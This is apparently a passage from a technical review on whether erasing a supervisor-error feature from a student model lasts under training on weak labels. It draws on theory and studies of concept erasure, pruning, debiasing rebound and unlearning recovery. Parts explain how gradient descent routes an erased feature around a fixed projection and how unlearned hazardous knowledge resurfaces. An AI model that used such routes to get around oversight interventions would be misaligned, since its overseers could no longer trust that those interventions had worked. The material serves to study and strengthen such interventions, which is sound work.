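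These calculations assume unlimited data. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) ask how many examples a pretrained network needs to learn a feature that its representation lacks. A ReLU outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. Their target function is a sum of *m* + 1 ReLUs, each responding to a different direction in a *d*-dimensional Gaussian input. The pretrained network has already learned *m* of these directions, and it has one spare unit with very small weights that point in a random direction.

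The readout trains much faster than the hidden layer, so at first its weights on the known features compensate for the missing one. Meanwhile the pretrained units barely move, and the spare unit turns towards the missing direction, which it could not do if the hidden layer were frozen. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the network can learn the new feature from a number of examples proportional to *d*, regardless of how many features it already has. The same number is not enough when training starts from random weights.

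An erased supervisor-error feature would be in much the same position as the missing direction. If the result carries over, a student that already does the task well would relearn the error more easily, because it would not have to learn everything else from the same labels. The proof assumes features at right angles to each other and labels without noise, and it relies on the difference in training speeds, so it does not give a usable number for a language model.

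### Getting around a fixed projection

Fixed erasure keeps blocking the same direction while the student trains. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, one for the truth and one for *e*, and a projection sets the *e* coordinate to zero on every forward pass. The readout has a weight of 1 on the truth coordinate.

The lower layer can now write *e* into the truth coordinate through a weight *w*, which starts at zero and follows dw/ds = c − w while the readout weight stays near 1. The coordinate drifts from *t* towards t + 0.5e, the same drift that made the fixed LEACE eraser fail in the earlier four-point example. The drift has no logarithmic delay because the readout already uses the coordinate. The projection still works as designed, but the error no longer passes through it.

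The error would take longer to return through a direction that the readout does not yet use. If the two weights on that path start out small and balanced, the two-layer equation applies unchanged, and half the error returns after 8.5 units of time when their product starts at 0.0001. The error will therefore usually return through the truth coordinate instead.

Now suppose that someone resets *b* to b₀ every *T* units. While *b* is much smaller than *c*, it grows exponentially, so just before each reset it is about

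b₀ · exp(2cT)

With b₀ = 0.0001, the approximation gives 0.0007 for T = 2 and 0.015 for T = 5. At T = 10 it no longer holds, and the exact equation gives 0.41, about four-fifths of *c*. Resets therefore keep the error small only if they come well before the half-recovery time.

Resets must come much sooner if each one clears *u* but leaves *v* at 1. In that case, *b* reaches about 0.05, a tenth of its full value, after only 0.1 units. Each round of regrowth also raises *v* slightly, and the next reset does not lower it, so the error returns a little faster each time.

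### Labels reward the signed error

To represent the supervisor's error *e*, a student sometimes needs to know more than where the supervisor is wrong. Let T be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let M be 1 where the supervisor is mistaken and 0 elsewhere. The weak label is then T − 2TM.

| | Supervisor correct (M = 0) | Supervisor mistaken (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (T = +1) | label +1, error 0 | label −1, error −2 |
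| Wrong answer (T = −1) | label −1, error 0 | label +1, error +2 |

If right and wrong answers are equally common and the supervisor misjudges both at the same rate, half of its mistakes are approvals and half are rejections. M is then uncorrelated with the label, and the best linear combination of T and M gives M a weight of zero. M alone doesn't determine which way the student should change its answer. To lower the loss, the student has to use the signed error, −2TM, which depends on the product of M and the truth, T.

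The 1,000-answer example is different because all its mistakes go in the same direction. Each label is T + 2M, so a linear readout can use M directly.

The growth equations all start from a correlation between a feature and the part of the label that the student has not yet fitted. Rawal and DeWeese's escape time is inversely proportional to the correlation between label and input, and their leading-order analysis gives no escape time when that correlation is zero. When mistakes go equally in both directions, first-order growth of this kind can rebuild the signed error, but not M as a linear feature on its own.

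Linear erasure can leave behind the components needed to rebuild a feature. In the balanced case, the part of the weak label that is uncorrelated with the truth is 2T(p − M), where T is the true label (±1), M is 1 when the supervisor is wrong and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the supervisor's error rate. Neither T nor M has any covariance with this product, so erasing it linearly can leave both in the activations, and a later nonlinear layer could multiply them together again.

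Some activations may already contain such products in a form that a linear probe can read. The product of two binary features is equivalent to their exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of them is true. In the LessWrong discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter suggests that models represent XORs by accident, since a probe can pick up the difference if a model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present.

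The evidence in that discussion is mixed. Another commenter trained probes on product reviews with the name Alice or Bob added at the front. Accuracy was above 90 per cent for the name and for the review's sentiment, but at most 75 per cent for their XOR. Even 75 per cent may overstate how well the model represents XOR, because a probe that detects only "at least one is true" would match XOR in three of the four combinations. But even a faint accidental copy of the signed error would matter, because the two-layer equation needs only a small starting value.

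### The general linear calculation

Fel and colleagues analyze the same problem in a linear network with many features. The inputs are the wanted features, which they call core features, and one unwanted feature. For weak labels, the core features correspond to whatever shows the truth, and the unwanted feature corresponds to the supervisor's error. An encoder matrix *W* turns the inputs into activations, a fixed projection *P* removes the directions that encode the unwanted feature, and a readout *w* produces the prediction.

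They start with a network that already fits its labels as well as a linear model can, so it makes full use of the unwanted feature. They also give each input its own direction in the activations, at right angles to the others, as a stand-in for pretraining. Without that assumption, erasure would make little sense, because a two-layer linear network trained from small weights to predict a single number ends up with all its features along one direction.

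After the erasure, the encoder's weights for the unwanted feature, written W•, change as follows:

dW•/ds = −(Pw) · E(δx•)

Here x• is the unwanted feature, δ is the prediction minus the label, and E is the average over the data. Neither factor depends on how much of the feature is left. *Pw* is the part of the readout that remains after the projection, and it is substantial because the network needs it to use the core features. E(δx•) was zero before the erasure, when the network fitted its labels. After the erasure it becomes −β• if the loss is squared, the erasure is exact and the unwanted feature is independent of the core features. β• is the feature's coefficient in the best linear prediction of the label, and it plays the role of *c*.

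The feature therefore begins to return with the first training step, which restores η‖Pw‖²β• of its coefficient, where η is the step size. In this model, ‖Pw‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients on the core features, so a student that relies more on those features also begins to rebuild the erased one faster. An imperfect eraser leaves some of the feature behind but barely changes how fast it returns. In Fel and colleagues' simulation, the correlation between the unwanted feature and one of the coordinates the readout uses was 0.02 just after erasure, 0.32 at time 0.15 and 0.61 at time 6.

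The new encoding grows along *Pw*, a direction that already carries the core features. Before the erasure, the truth and the error had separate directions, but afterwards they share one. A second eraser aimed at the rebuilt feature will therefore also remove some of the truth.

The old encoding also remains, because the projection blocks all gradients along the erased directions and leaves the weights there unchanged. Removing the projection at the end of training would therefore add the old encoding to the new one. If the network had trained to convergence, the coefficient on the unwanted feature would be 2β•, twice its value before the intervention.

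Stopping training early can help if the erased feature is correlated with the core features. The network can then recover some of its lost performance by relying more on the core features, and only later shifts that weight back to the erased feature. Fel and colleagues derive a formula for this under the simplifying assumption that the two routes to recovery have equal, constant learning rates.

With a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the best moment leaves only 2 per cent of the excess loss, and the unwanted feature has regained 53 per cent of its coefficient. An uncorrelated feature would have regained 86 per cent by the time the loss had fallen as far. With a correlation of 0.5, the same formulas give 62 per cent for the correlated feature and 67 per cent for the uncorrelated one, which is too small a difference to be of much use. In the 1,000-answer example, length is uncorrelated with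 the truth, so the only benefit of stopping early would be that length had not yet fully regained its coefficient.

### Residual networks

Most language models are residual networks, in which each block of layers takes a running vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its output to it. Fel and colleagues extend the two-layer analysis to a projection placed at one point in the stream.

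Every block adds to the stream, so gradients can flow directly through it to all the blocks below the projection. They push each of these blocks that can read the unwanted feature to write it into a direction that later layers already use. Only the final output weights of the block just below the projection are frozen along the erased direction. An earlier block can still write the feature in that direction, as long as another block moves it to a different direction before the projection.

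The feature can also return in layers above the projection, since later blocks may write into the erased direction again. In a language model, attention can bring the feature in from another position in the text. Keeping the direction clear throughout the upper layers would require a projection at each one, and the model could still encode the feature in a different direction.

The mathematics is less complete here than for the two-layer network. The result about the direction of the rebuild relies on treating the layers above the projection as linear at the moment of erasure. It describes one term in the gradient and does not prove where training ends up. The analysis also covers only networks that add each block's output directly to the stream, which excludes designs that normalise the stream after every addition.

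A small experiment supports the prediction. Fel and colleagues trained a network with six core inputs and one unwanted input, with a ReLU block on each side of the point where they later intervened. After 10,000 steps they erased the unwanted feature with a fixed projection and trained for another 6,000. The best possible accuracy was 79.2 per cent with the unwanted feature and 60.8 per cent without it. Within 100 steps of the erasure, a linear probe could again read the feature perfectly from the projected activations, and the network returned to its best possible accuracy.

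The rebuilt feature overlapped with the core features. When Fel and colleagues applied a new erasure during the first 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to between 42 and 56 per cent, below what the core features alone allow.

The choice of direction also mattered, as it did for INLP in the four-point example. Removing the direction of a least-squares probe, instead of the direction along which the activations covary with the unwanted feature, left the feature perfectly readable, so gradient descent had nothing to rebuild, and accuracy stayed at 79 per cent.

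Recovery on weak labels would probably be slower than in this experiment, where the unwanted feature was a single clean input that added 18 percentage points of accuracy on the training labels. If a supervisor is wrong 5 per cent of the time, for reasons the student can only partly represent, the gradient towards rebuilding the feature would be weaker. The network had also learned to use the feature before the erasure, whereas a student that has never trained on weak labels may have the supervisor-error feature in its activations without using it. That second difference matters less than it may seem, because in the linear model gradient descent rebuilds the feature using the readout's existing weights on the truth.

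### What linear models leave out

With squared loss, gradient descent stops pushing the student towards the error when b = c. With cross-entropy, if the student can fit every weak label, as in the 1,000-answer example, the loss keeps falling as the student's predictions become more confident, so the push weakens but never reaches zero. AdamW rescales gradients, so even a weight with a tiny gradient can change by a normal-sized step, which could shorten the logarithmic delay considerably.

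More importantly, a nonlinear network can keep a feature in a form that linear erasure does not remove. Consider a ReLU unit whose input is 2*t* + *e*, where *t* and *e* are each +1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common. Another coordinate of the activations equals *e*. LEACE sets that coordinate to zero and subtracts *e*/2, the average effect of *e*, from the unit's output.

| Truth *t* | Error *e* | Unit's output | After LEACE |
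|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The output is now 1 + *t* + *te*/2, where *t* is the truth and *e* is the error. It averages 1 whether *e* is positive or negative, so a linear probe cannot recover *e*. But a positive *e* still raises the output when *t* is +1 and lowers it when *t* is −1. A later nonlinear layer that can tell the two values of *t* apart can therefore recover *e*.

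Fel and colleagues show that ReLU layers contain such product codes even without training. After linear erasure in an untrained version of their network, a nonlinear probe predicted the unwanted feature with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. In the trained network, just after the first erasure, the R² was 0.90 to 0.93.

However, the network does not immediately use the code. Before the erasure it could get the feature from a linear direction, so no later layer had learned to decode the product. The code and its decoder each lower the loss very little while the other is weak or missing, so both develop slowly. Rebuilding the linear version doesn't have this problem, so it happens first unless something prevents it. If someone keeps removing the linear version, the nonlinear code and its decoder have time to develop, as they did when Fel and colleagues refitted their projection often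 enough.

Where the eraser sits in the network therefore affects what can come back. If it sits just before a linear readout, the student cannot use a product code, because no weighted sum of the activations can turn the code into a prediction correlated with the error. If it sits earlier in the network, any nonlinear layer after it could decode the product code.

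## Experiments that erase a concept once and then train on data that rewards it

The equations for small networks predict that an erased feature will return if the training labels reward it, perhaps starting at the first step. Several groups have run similar experiments on real networks, although none of them erased supervisor errors. They erased class labels from images, or place names or gender from language models, and then trained on data in which the erased concept was useful. The reward for recovering the concept was very large in some experiments and slight in others, which explains some of the differences in their results.

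### Erasing the training label itself

Quirke and Belrose erased the label that networks then had to predict, which is the strongest possible reward for recovering an erased concept. They applied LEACE to three image datasets so that every class in a dataset had the same average image, then trained networks on the edited images. The networks could then learn about the classes only from nonlinear patterns.

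They measured difficulty by description length, the area under the curve that plots validation loss against the number of training examples. It is shorter for a network that learns from fewer examples. These are their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after they had normalised each pixel:

| Network | Unedited images | After LEACE | After quadratic erasure (QLEACE) |
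|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

LEACE increased the description length by 19 per cent for the multilayer perceptron, the simplest of these networks, but by only 2 per cent for ConvNeXt, which is within the variation between runs. Quirke and Belrose nevertheless report a slowdown in all their experiments. Larger networks did not overcome it, and beyond about 500 to 1,000 neurons, extra width no longer reduced the description length for either the original or the edited images.

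Linear erasure therefore delayed learning but did not prevent it, even though the whole training signal rewarded the erased concept. The images stayed edited throughout training, so these networks could not undo the erasure and had to work around it. A student trained on weak labels can undo a one-time erasure, which should make recovery easier. But these networks had nothing to learn except the erased concept, whereas a student can fit most of its weak labels by predicting the correct answer, which should make recovery less likely.

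Quirke and Belrose derived QLEACE to remove more information, which might be expected to delay the concept's return for longer. It gives every class the same mean and covariance matrix, so no quadratic classifier can beat a constant guess. Each class has its own transformation, chosen to change the images as little as possible.

In the two simpler networks in the table, QLEACE slowed learning much more than LEACE did. In Swin and ConvNeXt, it slowed learning more than any other method at first, and after 10 epochs (passes through the training data) it still looked like the best eraser. But after about 16 epochs the loss fell sharply and ended lower than on unedited images, which Quirke and Belrose call backfiring.

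QLEACE backfires because its transformation depends on each image's label, so the edit can reveal the label. In a one-pixel example with two equally common classes, the pixel in class A is 0 or 1, each half the time. In class B, it is 0.5 three-quarters of the time and otherwise 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both classes have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 in class A and 0.25 in class B. QLEACE brings both standard deviations to 0.375 by shrinking class A towards the mean and stretching class B away from it.

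| | Pixel values before | Pixel values after |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0, 1 | 0.125, 0.875 |
| Class B | 0, 0.5, 1 | −0.25, 0.5, 1.25 |

Before the edit, a pixel value of 0 could belong to either class. Afterwards the classes share no values, so a flexible enough network can tell them apart perfectly, even though their means and variances match.

Nobody could use such an eraser on supervisor errors, because it requires knowing whether the supervisor was wrong on each training example. Anyone who knew that could correct the labels instead. A practical eraser has to apply the same transformation to every example.

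Quirke and Belrose tested a quadratic method that applies LEACE and then projects out the directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. It did not backfire, but in most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. They suspect that removing high-variance directions makes images easier to learn from, though their test was inconclusive. They also adjusted the images directly by gradient descent until little quadratic information remained. This made learning harder in every architecture without backfiring, but the method doesn't produce a transformation that can be applied to new examples. They recommend LEACE as reliable and advise caution with all the quadratic methods.

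### Pruning the neurons for place names

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed a concept from the network instead of from its inputs. They used small language models fine-tuned for named entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and organisations in news text. In each model, they ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

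Their main measure is F1, which combines the share of the model's marked names that are correct with the share of real names it finds. A perfect score is 1. The table gives averages over three runs and includes a control in which they pruned the same number of neurons at random.

| | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
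|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

In a single run scored only on place names, DistilBERT's F1 fell from 0.959 to 0.049 after its place-name neurons were pruned, then recovered to 0.941 after two epochs of retraining. Pruning the neurons for personal names instead produced a similar pattern.

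However, the collapse does not show that the pruning was precise. The overall F1 also covers people and organisations, so DistilBERT, with half its neurons removed, must have lost those as well. In DistilGPT2, random pruning did more damage than targeted pruning, so the targeted neurons were not the ones that mattered most to its performance. Lo and colleagues take the slower recovery after random pruning as evidence that rapid relearning is specific to concept neurons, but the randomly pruned model also had more to relearn. Both versions of DistilGPT2 finished above their starting score, probably because the original had trained for only three epochs and retraining added eight.

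When the concept came back in DistilBERT, it shifted towards earlier layers. Before pruning, the last layer held 22 per cent of the neurons that responded strongly to place names, and layer 4 held 14 per cent. After retraining, the last layer held 9 per cent and layer 4 held 20 per cent. These figures are adjusted for the number of neurons left in each layer. The concept also moved to earlier layers in DistilGPT2, but in GPT-2 it spread fairly evenly across the layers.

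The neurons that took over the concept had often responded to related words before pruning. One neuron in DistilBERT, for example, had responded most strongly to a mixed set of words that included "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs of retraining it still responded to both, but it responded most strongly to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is loose. Even so, the pattern fits the calculation by Fel and colleagues, in which gradient descent rebuilds an erased feature along directions the network already uses. Checking only the pruned layer would miss much of the recovered concept, and pruning again would damage whatever else the new neurons encode.

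This experiment suggests how fast a concept can return under a strong reward, since the retraining labels were correct and directly marked the place names. Pruning is cruder than linear erasure because it can destroy much unrelated information while leaving the target concept readable from the remaining neurons.

### Removing gender before fine-tuning

Research on social bias gives a closer parallel, because the later training data only partly reward the removed concept. Pretrained language models learn stereotypes, such as an association between surgeons and men. Engineers have tried to remove these before fine-tuning, hoping that one round of debiasing would protect every later use of the model. But fine-tuning data often contain the same stereotypes.

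Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, came closest to one-shot linear erasure. They used Sent-Debias, a method that estimates a few directions related to the bias and subtracts them from the model's word embeddings:

h′ = h − γ · (the part of h along the bias directions)

Setting γ to 1 removes that part, and larger values reverse it. They applied this to RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, and then fine-tuned the whole model to predict occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. The biographies contained no pronouns, but words such as "mother" still gave clues to gender.

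For each of 28 occupations, they compared how often the classifier recognised people whose biographies had originally used "she" with how often it recognised those whose biographies had used "he". Debiasing made almost no difference to the gaps. The classifier recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original pronoun was "he", whatever the value of γ. Even at γ = 50, the disparities across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those in the unmodified model.

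A second comparison helps to explain why. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa with random weights, which could not have contained any stereotypes at the start. Its disparities correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model. The randomly initialized model could therefore learn the bias from the fine-tuning data alone, just as a student can learn its supervisor's errors from weak labels. On a second task, detecting toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64.

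Changing the fine-tuning data did not solve the problem either. Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation barely changed the disparities, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the original pattern. On the toxicity task, removing every comment that mentioned certain identity terms, such as "gay", largely eliminated the usual pattern of bias in a network without pretraining, but not in RoBERTa, which had probably learned the associations from its pretraining text. Bias could thus come from either the pretrained model or the fine-tuning data, and removing one source did not remove the other.

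It is less clear that Sent-Debias removed gender. Steed and colleagues tested the removal by checking which pronoun the model preferred in sentences such as "he is a surgeon" and "she is a surgeon". A model can pass this test even if a new probe could still read gender from its activations. Some of the bias after fine-tuning may therefore have come from gender information that was never removed, which would not count as re-emergence.

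### Watching bias rise during training

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tracked bias during fine-tuning. They debiased seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families in three ways. One method removes gender information from the hidden layers by orthogonal projection, another retrains the model on text with the gendered words swapped, and the third retrains it with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. All three methods reduced bias in tests of the pretrained models.

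Kaneko and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on three tasks. The debiased models were generally less biased than the originals after training on sentence similarity, but generally more biased after training on biographies or on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They also measured bias in two of the models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, every 500 steps for 5,500 steps. Bias rose on all three tasks in both the original and debiased models.

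They distinguish bias in the text from bias in the labels. The sentences "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are harmless as a pair, but labeling the first as implying the second teaches the model that nurses are women. Label bias of this kind corresponds to a systematic error in weak labels. However, their experiments do not measure the two biases separately. A rise in bias also does not prove that the labels caused it, because a removed ability can return during training on unrelated data.

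The more disproportionately a task's text mentioned men, the larger the share of debiased models whose bias increased. Kaneko and colleagues treat this as a sign that the text matters. The amount of training could explain the result equally well, because the three tasks fall in the same order by number of training examples: about 5,700 for sentence similarity, 251,000 for biographies and 393,000 for inference.

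Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, debiased BERT-base by swapping gendered words, then fine-tuned it on samples of 100 to 10,000 examples, none of which contained words for women. Smaller samples left the model less biased. With the sample size fixed, they also varied the share of examples that contained words for women, and the bias after training varied with that share.

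Liu, Afshari and colleagues measured bias with the StereoSet score, the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotyped completion to an anti-stereotyped one, so 50 means no preference. The debiased model scored 53.20. Fine-tuning it on sentence similarity raised the score to 54.53, on biographies to 54.78 and on inference to 54.94. They conclude that the debiased model's score before fine-tuning is an approximate lower bound on its bias after training on biased data.

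The size of this return depends on the baseline. *MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) reports a score of 60.28 for the original BERT-base. If the two sets of scores are comparable, debiasing removed about 7 points and fine-tuning restored between a fifth and a quarter of them. That is a much smaller rebound than DistilBERT's recovery of place names.

Liu, Afshari and colleagues attribute the rebound to forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned from debiasing. To test this, they identified the attention heads (components that move information between words) that debiasing had improved, and penalised changes to them during fine-tuning. The penalty lowered the StereoSet score from 54.53 to 53.55 after training on sentence similarity, but only from 54.78 to 54.67 after training on biographies. They attribute the smaller effect to the stronger bias in the biographies.

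A penalty that keeps weights near their debiased values may therefore work least well when the data most reward the removed concept. But the evidence is mixed, because the same penalty reduced bias in the model's occupation predictions from 0.013 to 0.003.

### When debiasing carries over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on one dataset while suppressing a bias, then replaced its last layer and fine-tuned the whole model again without suppressing anything.

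In their simplest experiment, the task was to detect hate speech, and the bias was a tendency to flag harmless sentences because they name a group, such as Muslims. The first stage used half of a dataset, and they penalised the model if removing the group's name from a sentence changed its prediction. The second stage used the other half. The table shows how far the false-alarm rate for individual groups differed from the overall rate, so lower is better. The template sentences are a separate set of 77,000 artificial examples.

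| Training | Bias on template sentences | Bias on held-out posts |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages, no suppression | 17.67 | 37.44 |
| Both stages, suppression in the first only | 10.02 | 34.34 |
| Second half of the data only, with suppression | 4.82 | 18.68 |

Suppression in the first stage gave about 60 per cent of the improvement from direct suppression on the template sentences, but only about 17 per cent on ordinary posts from the same source as the training data. The improvement on ordinary posts was small enough to be within the variation between runs. Jin and colleagues consider the results on ordinary posts less reliable because fewer of those posts mention the groups. But the gap between the two kinds of text also fits partial relearning, since the bias persisted most on text that resembled the later training data.

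They also tested adversarial debiasing, which is closer to erasure. A classifier is trained to predict a sensitive attribute from the model's activations, while the model is trained to make that prediction fail. They used this to reduce bias against African American dialect, then trained the model on another dataset. Its accuracy on harmless posts in the dialect was 81.2 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent for a model trained on both datasets without debiasing. For gender bias, they trained models first on biographies and then on working out whom a pronoun refers to. Debiasing reduced the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from 10.54 to 9.27, but a model trained only on the second task had a gap of 8.04.

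Freezing the debiased layers during the second stage gave mixed results. In one transfer between hate-speech datasets, it reduced bias on the template sentences from 12.23 to 7.82, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had brought some of the bias back. In the opposite direction, freezing raised the bias from 6.86 to 8.24, and in the dialect experiment it cut accuracy from 81.2 to 64.8 per cent. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model is less expressive, so it relies on simple but misleading patterns. Freezing keeps the information in the activations the same, but it doesn't control how a new last layer uses that information.

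### Why the studies disagree

The results of Kaneko and colleagues conflict with those of Jin and colleagues less than the Kaneko paper argues. Jin and colleagues claim only that some of the benefit survives, and their result on gender, the one most comparable with Kaneko and colleagues' work, is one of their weakest. Kaneko and colleagues also describe the earlier evidence as one model and two datasets, both about gender, but Jin and colleagues used six datasets covering three kinds of bias.

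The choice of measure accounts for some of what remains. He, Xia and colleagues compared several debiasing methods on BERT-base after the same fine-tuning on biographies. They included Sent-Debias, the projection method that Steed and colleagues used, and Context-Debias, the method based on orthogonal projection that Kaneko and colleagues tested. They also included FairFil and MABEL, which train the model to represent sentences similarly when only their gendered words differ.

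| Method used before fine-tuning | Overall gap between men and women (percentage points) | Typical gap within an occupation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 14.4 |
| Sent-Debias | 1.18 | 14.4 |
| Context-Debias | 0.93 | 13.7 |
| FairFil | 0.75 | 14.2 |
| MABEL | 0.60 | 13.2 |

MABEL halved the overall gender gap, and the reduction survived fine-tuning. But no method reduced the typical gap within an occupation (a root mean square) by more than about a twelfth. The typical gap is the better guide to whether the model still uses gender, because opposite errors, such as favouring men among surgeons and women among nurses, partly cancel out in the overall gap.

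Sent-Debias had no effect on either measure, as Steed and colleagues also found. The overall gap shrank slightly with Context-Debias, but Kaneko and colleagues had found that the same method increased bias in the same model on the same task. When the gap is only about one percentage point, differences in fine-tuning details could reverse the result.

Whether a bias returns also depends on the debiasing method. Sent-Debias changes the embeddings, and the model then learns the task with gender available as a clue. Jin and colleagues trained their model on the task while suppressing the bias, so it had to learn to fit the labels another way. They found that this reduced both the model's reliance on group names and the gradient of that reliance with respect to the weights, and that both stayed low throughout later fine-tuning. In the growth equations, the push towards the unwanted feature was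 weak because the model could already fit the labels without it.

Under this explanation, the most encouraging result in the debiasing literature may be the least likely to carry over to weak labels. A hate-speech classifier can learn to fit its labels without relying on group names, because other words usually show whether a post is hateful. But a student cannot fit its supervisor's systematic mistakes by predicting the correct answers, so training keeps pushing it to learn those mistakes.

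These results may also not hold for larger models. The largest models in these debiasing studies have roughly 350 million parameters, far fewer than the students that weak-to-strong research is meant to represent. Liu, Afshari and colleagues cite evidence that very large models forget less during fine-tuning, which would help a one-time edit last. But Burns and colleagues expect more capable models to predict their supervisors' mistakes more easily, which would make the erased feature more likely to return.

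### How supervisor errors differ from gender and place names

Training on weak labels would usually reward a student less for representing the supervisor's errors than the image and pruning experiments rewarded their models for relearning the erased concepts. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and the supervisor mislabels the same share *p* of each. The true answers then fail to explain a fraction 4p(1 − p) of the variance in the weak labels, which is 19 per cent at an error rate of 5 per cent, 36 per cent at 10 per cent, and 84 per cent at 30 per cent. In Quirke and Belrose's work, the erased concept explained all the variation in the labels. The effective reward may be well below these figures because the student can use only the part of the error that it can predict. If the supervisor is fairly accurate and its errors are irregular, the erased feature might return slowly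 and partially, as in the StereoSet scores. A poor supervisor with a simple bias might produce something closer to DistilBERT's two-epoch recovery.

Supervisor errors may also be harder to reconstruct. Place names and words such as "mother" appear in the text, so a language model can read them again from its input after an engineer has removed them from a later layer. An error that depends on the length of an answer is about as easy to recover. But a human supervisor might be fooled by arguments that sound rigorous and contain a subtle flaw, and a student would need several layers of processing to recognise such arguments. Needing those layers would not slow the error's return much if the eraser acted on a late layer, because the earlier layers would still compute most of what the student needs.

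Because the debiasing studies mainly measure model predictions, they cannot show whether a feature came back in its old form, came back in another form, or was never fully removed. A classifier can become biased again by relying on words associated with gender, even if the original gender direction stays erased. With weak labels, these possibilities call for different remedies. Refitting the eraser might remove a feature that has moved to a new direction, but it would do little about errors the student memorised from individual examples.

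These experiments also can't show how relearning a supervisor's errors affects a student's accuracy on the real task. Relearning place names made DistilBERT better at its real task, whereas a student that relearns its supervisor's errors gets worse at the real task even as it matches the weak labels more closely.

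## What relearning after unlearning shows

An erased concept can return because the erasure only hid the information and further training uncovered it, or because the erasure removed the information and the model relearned it from the new data. Either could explain why DistilBERT regained the concept of place names after pruning, since the retraining labels marked place names directly.

Researchers in machine unlearning have done the most to separate these causes. Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge, such as private details or hazardous biology, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers need to know whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, because hidden knowledge can resurface when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

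Training on weak labels may bring back a supervisor-error feature that an eraser only hid, and it can also teach the feature to a student that lacks it. The feature could therefore return even after complete removal if the student keeps training on those labels.

### A control for hidden knowledge

The standard control is a model that never had the knowledge and trains on the same new data. Anything the control learns comes from that data. If the erased model recovers faster or further than the control, some of the information probably survived the erasure.

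Researchers can also choose new data that could not teach the erased knowledge. Suppose a student in the 1,000-answer example has learned to approve every long answer, and an engineer then erases length. The 600 short answers are all the same length, and the supervisor labelled them all correctly, so they could not teach the student to approve long wrong answers. The engineer can therefore separate the two causes by training the student on only the short answers.

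| Further training on | If the eraser hid the feature | If the eraser removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers only | Mistakes on long answers may return | Mistakes on long answers stay away |
| All 1,000 weak labels | Mistakes return, probably quickly | Mistakes return about as fast as in the control |

Only the top row tests the eraser by itself. In the bottom row, the mistakes come back either way, and interpreting how quickly they return requires the control.

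### Facts that cannot be guessed from one another

The reference experiment comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They consider a fact removed if the weights after unlearning do not depend on what the fact was. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had truly lost the date should have ended up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, the weights after unlearning should have zero mutual information with the answer, which means that knowing the weights does not help predict it.

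Nobody can compute how much unlearned information remains in a language model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They make the model unlearn a set of independent facts, such as the dates of unrelated events, then retrain it on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. Because one event's date does not reveal another's, a model that regains the dates left out of retraining must still have contained them.

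The experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. One raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts while keeping its loss low on other text. Another trains it on wrong answers. The third, RMU, distorts the model's activations on unwanted subjects, which makes it the closest of the three to an eraser. The facts covered dates of twentieth-century events, academic subjects, and hazardous knowledge. Each test set had 157 questions.

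Their measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, retraining still brought back most of the unlearned dates.

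The questions were multiple choice, so the recovery rate would be above zero even after complete removal. If the original model scored 60 per cent and guessing would score 25, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 42 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent would then mean that about four-fifths of the accuracy above chance had returned.

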